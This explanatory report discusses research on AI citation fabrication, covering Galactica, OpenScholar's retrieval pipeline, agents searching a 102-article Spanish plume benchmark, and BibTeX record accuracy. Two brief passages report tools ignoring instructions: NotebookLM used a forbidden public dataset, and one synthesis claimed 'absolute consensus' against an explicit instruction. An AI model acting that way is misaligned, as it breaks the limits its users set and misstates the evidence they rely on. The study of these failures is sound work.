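| 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |

All five models were trained on the same corpus, so differences in coverage cannot explain why the largest was right about seven times as often as the smallest on machine-learning concepts. Storage capacity probably explains much of the gap. At the earlier estimate of 150 bits per title, the titles of 48 million papers contain about 7 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model could store 250 million bits and the largest 240 billion.

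The largest model therefore had ample room for the titles, but it still missed nearly half of the machine-learning papers. Most of those papers were probably in its training data, because the field posts much of its work on arXiv. The models also tended to name more popular papers than those the arXiv authors had cited. This bias was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, which fits the earlier evidence that models better recall records that recur often.

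The accuracy figures do not show how many wrong answers were inventions, since a wrong but real paper and a non-existent one both count as errors. Taylor and colleagues ran the same tests on conventional search indexes of the references in their corpus, and the best index for each test found 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2% of the right papers. An index can only return references it contains, so its wrong answers were all existing entries. Galactica was right more often, but it could also generate a title that nobody had written. It also had no obvious way to leave a citation blank, because a title normally followed the opening marker in its training text.

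Taylor and colleagues expected closed papers and textbooks to improve Galactica considerably, but they had none to test this with. Their result on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether models answer truthfully, gives some reason for doubt. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, an older general-purpose Meta model. Because they had selected Galactica's corpus carefully, they conclude that the data alone do not explain why models do badly on this test. However, TruthfulQA covers topics such as health, law and finance rather than references.

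### Retrieval from open papers

In 2023, Hannaneh Hajishirzi told the *Chronicle* that paywalls might explain ChatGPT's false references. Hajishirzi later worked on a system that answers research questions without access to paywalled papers. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. A retriever searches a store of open-access papers, cut into blocks of 250 words, for the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question. Further searches add abstracts from Semantic Scholar and papers from academic websites.
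2. A second program scores the passages for relevance, keeps at most three from any paper, and passes the best ones to a language model. For questions that need several papers, it passes ten.
3. The language model writes an answer with numbered citations, each tied to one of the passages.
4. The model generates comments on its draft, searches again if something is missing, revises the answer, and adds citations to claims that need them.

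The full store holds 45 million papers, though the tests used an earlier version that included papers only up to January 2023. If the web search finds a paywalled paper, OpenScholar uses only its abstract, so the system has no paywalled full text.

Asai and colleagues counted how many of the cited papers did not exist. The first three systems below answered from memory.

| System | Non-existent papers, computer science | Non-existent papers, biomedicine |
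|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0% | 0% |

OpenScholar-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with extra training on scientific questions. Although the underlying model was nearly the same, the share of fabricated references fell from over nine in ten to none. Subscription journals were as closed as before, so opening them was not necessary to stop the fabrication.

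OpenScholar fabricated no citations largely because of its design. The language model cites a passage by its number, so it never has to generate a bibliographic record. With only 1,000 papers, OpenScholar would still cite only real ones, though it would omit nearly everything relevant. We can therefore learn little from the test about what a closed-book model would do after training on more papers, but the result is evidence against the idea that a system without the literature has to make it up.

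The other rates in the table are surprisingly high compared with the 6% to 29% of references that GPT-4o fabricated in Linardon and colleagues' reviews of mental disorders. The questions in Asai and colleagues' tests came from experts and were often very specialised, which probably explains part of the difference. Their title matching may also contribute, since a strict rule would count a slightly garbled title as an invention.

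Other research assistants also take their references from retrieved records. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that links claims in its reports to papers with DOIs. They list the limits of open-access literature among the agent's constraints, but they benchmarked only its data analysis, so they have no figures for its references.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

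OpenScholar still cites real papers for claims they do not support. Asai and colleagues measured recall, the share of statements needing a source that have one supporting them, and precision, the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. They combined the two into an F1 score from 0 to 100. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 50 would mean that both were 50%.

On computer-science questions, OpenScholar-8B scored 47.9 for citation support and GPT-4o without retrieval scored 0.1. Even when GPT-4o cited a real paper, the abstract usually did not support the statement. Asai and colleagues checked only abstracts for the models without retrieval, so this test may be too harsh, since the full text could have contained the support. They also say OpenScholar's score may be too low, because a citation in the next sentence sometimes supports a statement without its own citation.

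A paywall cannot explain why a model misuses a passage already in its input. The choice of passages made a large difference. Without the relevance scoring in step 2, OpenScholar-8B's citation score fell from 47.9 to 28.2, though it had the same papers to search.

More text could make the answers worse. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but with more than ten its answers and citations both got worse, and its citation score fell as low as 10. OpenScholar-8B, which had extra training, handled up to 20 passages.

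Retrieval also reduced omissions. As is common for models without retrieval, GPT-4o on its own covered too few topics and studies, and scientists preferred its answers to those written by experts in only 32% of comparisons. With OpenScholar's retrieval, they preferred GPT-4o's answers in 70%, mainly because those answers covered more. The scientists still found that OpenScholar sometimes missed the most representative papers. Asai and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to fields where access to papers is more restricted, which is where paywalls would be most likely to cause omissions.

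Commercial search tools also sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims. In a 2025 study cited by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Wu and others checked whether the sources that models cite for medical claims support them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements.

### What agents did when they could not get in

In the Spanish plume test described earlier, without a library login, Codex missed 60 of the 102 articles and Claude Code missed 87. If gaps in access lead models to invent content, both agents had many opportunities to do so.

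Yet every article they named in those searches exists. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the same search with three online assistants, which also named no invented articles. ChatGPT Deep Research found 40 of the articles, Gemini Deep Research found 16 and the web version of Claude found 7. Together, the five tools found only 57 of the 102 articles.

Two of their reports gave wrong titles for real articles, so those references were corrupted rather than fabricated. Gemini also reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

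Al Kalbani and colleagues found one invented article, with a DOI that belongs to an unrelated paper, in a search by Google's NotebookLM. They had excluded that search from the scores because NotebookLM had used the public dataset from the original review, against instructions. The only tool known to have had the benchmark's data was therefore also the only one that invented an article. A single case proves little, but this one fits poorly with the coverage explanation.

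The prompt may have helped prevent inventions. It required evidence that the phrase "Spanish plume" appears in each article, which a tool cannot easily supply for an article it has not found. A looser request for a reading list might produce more inventions. Each tool ran only once on each task, so chance could account for some of the differences between tools.

### Testing the "missing middle"

According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, Poe and Dryer argued in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2026 that literature reviews written by AI have a "missing middle". Such reviews cite a few founding works, often from the 1980s and early 1990s, and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blamed publishers' barriers to access. Their claim is about omission, so testing it requires a body of literature whose full extent is known.

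The Spanish plume articles meet that requirement. The five tools together found 21 of the 27 articles published from 2020 onwards (78%), but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%) and two of the four older ones. The login test shows whether access was responsible. The middle row below is calculated from the totals and the other two rows.

| Year of publication | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
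|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 (18 articles) | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| 2000–2019 (57 articles) | 37% | 86% | 9% | 82% |
| From 2020 (27 articles) | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

The login helped both agents most with articles from 2000 to 2019. With it, Codex found a larger share of these than of the newest articles, and Claude Code found nearly as large a share of these as of the newest. This supports Poe and Dryer's view that lack of access causes the omissions.

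However, the results show only part of the pattern they described. Without the login, both agents found fewer articles the further back they went, with no rise for the oldest. The benchmark has only four articles from before 1995, too few to show whether the tools favour founding works. The other 14 in the top row date from 1995 to 1999, part of Poe and Dryer's missing middle. Even with the login, Claude Code missed most of the articles in that row, so something other than the lack of a subscription must have kept it from finding them.

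### Barriers that were not paywalls

One likely reason is that some older articles are online only as scanned images, and a search for a phrase cannot match words inside an image. Wiley publishes *Weather*, the journal with the most articles in the benchmark, and offers the text of issues from before about 2005 only as scans. The five tools found only 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of the 11 articles of that age in other journals.

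Some databases do not search the full text even when it is available. Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, so even a reader with the required subscription will not find an article there that mentions a phrase only in its discussion. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full texts.

Websites also blocked the agents. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors, and cut off Claude Code after 15 results. Codex could use the American Meteorological Society's website and found 8 of the society's 11 articles without a login, but the site blocked Claude Code even from free articles.

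Al Kalbani and colleagues point out that logging in gave the agents the university's subscriptions and also let them past some of the websites that had blocked them. The 40 extra articles that Codex found therefore reflect both changes, and the effect of paywalls alone could be much smaller.

### When the tools had every article

Al Kalbani and colleagues next removed the access problem by giving Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM PDFs of all 102 articles. This is a better test of false findings and quotations, which depend on the full text. Each tool had to fill in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A separate program compared each quotation with the PDF.

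| Tool | Quotations given | Word for word | Wording altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 101 | 101 | 0 |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 7 |

The coverage explanation is more plausible for quotations, because a model needs the text, in its input or its memory, to quote it accurately. But NotebookLM had the same PDFs as the others and still changed the wording of seven quotations. Of its 94 exact quotations, 52 were not on the page it cited.

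NotebookLM made a worse mistake when the tools wrote a synthesis of the articles. It attributed a quotation to a 2024 article on windstorms in France, but the sentence comes word for word from a referee's comment on the manuscript and does not appear in the article. This would be hard to detect without checking the article, because both the article and the sentence are real.

All three tools also overstated how much the articles discussed the Spanish plume. The original review found that 18 articles discuss it in substance and 84 mention it only in passing. The tools recognised all 18, but Claude Code also classed 40% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. A review that relied on these judgements would greatly exaggerate how much research exists on the topic.

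Two specialists in severe storms rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each, and found them largely accurate but with little insight. The tools' answers about where the literature agrees were too confident. One tool wrote that there was "absolute consensus", despite an instruction not to claim consensus that the articles did not demonstrate.

Some of the errors came from the literature. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as do several of the articles. In the original 1968 definition, it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Access to more papers would not prevent a model from repeating a published mistake, and could make the mistake look better supported.

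### Correcting the bibliographic record

Bibliographic records are public, so a model with web search should be able to copy one correctly even if the paper is behind a paywall. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, using 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave three models, all with web search, each paper's title and first author, or both authors if there were two, and asked for its record in BibTeX, a standard format for references.

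The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were correct in every field. Most of the errors were omissions, which accounted for 10.1% of fields. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% came from a different paper or the wrong version. Because every paper was real and the models had its title, the test measures how often models corrupt references, not how often they would make up a paper.

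The researchers divided the papers into highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, papers with few citations, and papers from 2025 and 2026. Each percentage below is the share of fields that were correct.

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Few citations | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| Recent | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. GPT-5 did not search at all for 49 papers, nearly all of them highly cited, and still got 85.1% of the fields right. But the groups of papers differ in more than how well the model remembers them. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although both years are after its knowledge cutoff. The researchers attribute that drop to delays before search engines list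 new papers.

Failure to search explains little of the problem. The models searched for over 97% of the recent papers, and GPT-5 typically consulted more than 60 sources for each one. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. Gemini's much better results on recent papers suggest that the quality of the search tool, or how well the model uses it, matters a lot.

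Paywalls did make it harder for the researchers to establish the correct answers. They used clibib, a program that fetches records through a server run by the reference manager Zotero. It retrieved a valid record for only 49.4% of the medical papers, which the researchers attribute largely to paywalled journal pages that the server could not process. PubMed had records for many of these papers, so the information was often available despite the paywall.

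The researchers then used clibib in two ways to correct the models' mistakes. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude could call it while they searched. In the second, each model wrote a record using ordinary web search. Software then fetched the database's version, checked that the titles were similar, and had the model revise its record field by field, giving priority to the database.

| Correct fields | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
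|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| clibib during the search | 86.7% | 84.0% | Not tested |
| Separate revision with clibib | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |

When revision was a separate step, 91.5% of fields were correct overall, and the share of fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. This revision introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the models called clibib during the search.

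These gains are probably larger than a user would see. The correct answers came partly from clibib, so a model that copied clibib's output would often match them even where the database was wrong. The separate revision also had an easier task, because its software looked up each paper with the web address or DOI from the benchmark's data, while a model calling clibib during its search had to find the address or DOI first.

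The same kind of lookup could help catch fabricated references, since a made-up paper should have no record, but treating every failed lookup as proof of fabrication would flag many real papers too. Every paper in the test was real, yet when the models called clibib during their searches, 11.1% of the lookups found nothing. For AI papers the figure was 18.2%, partly because workshop papers and preprints often have no DOI.
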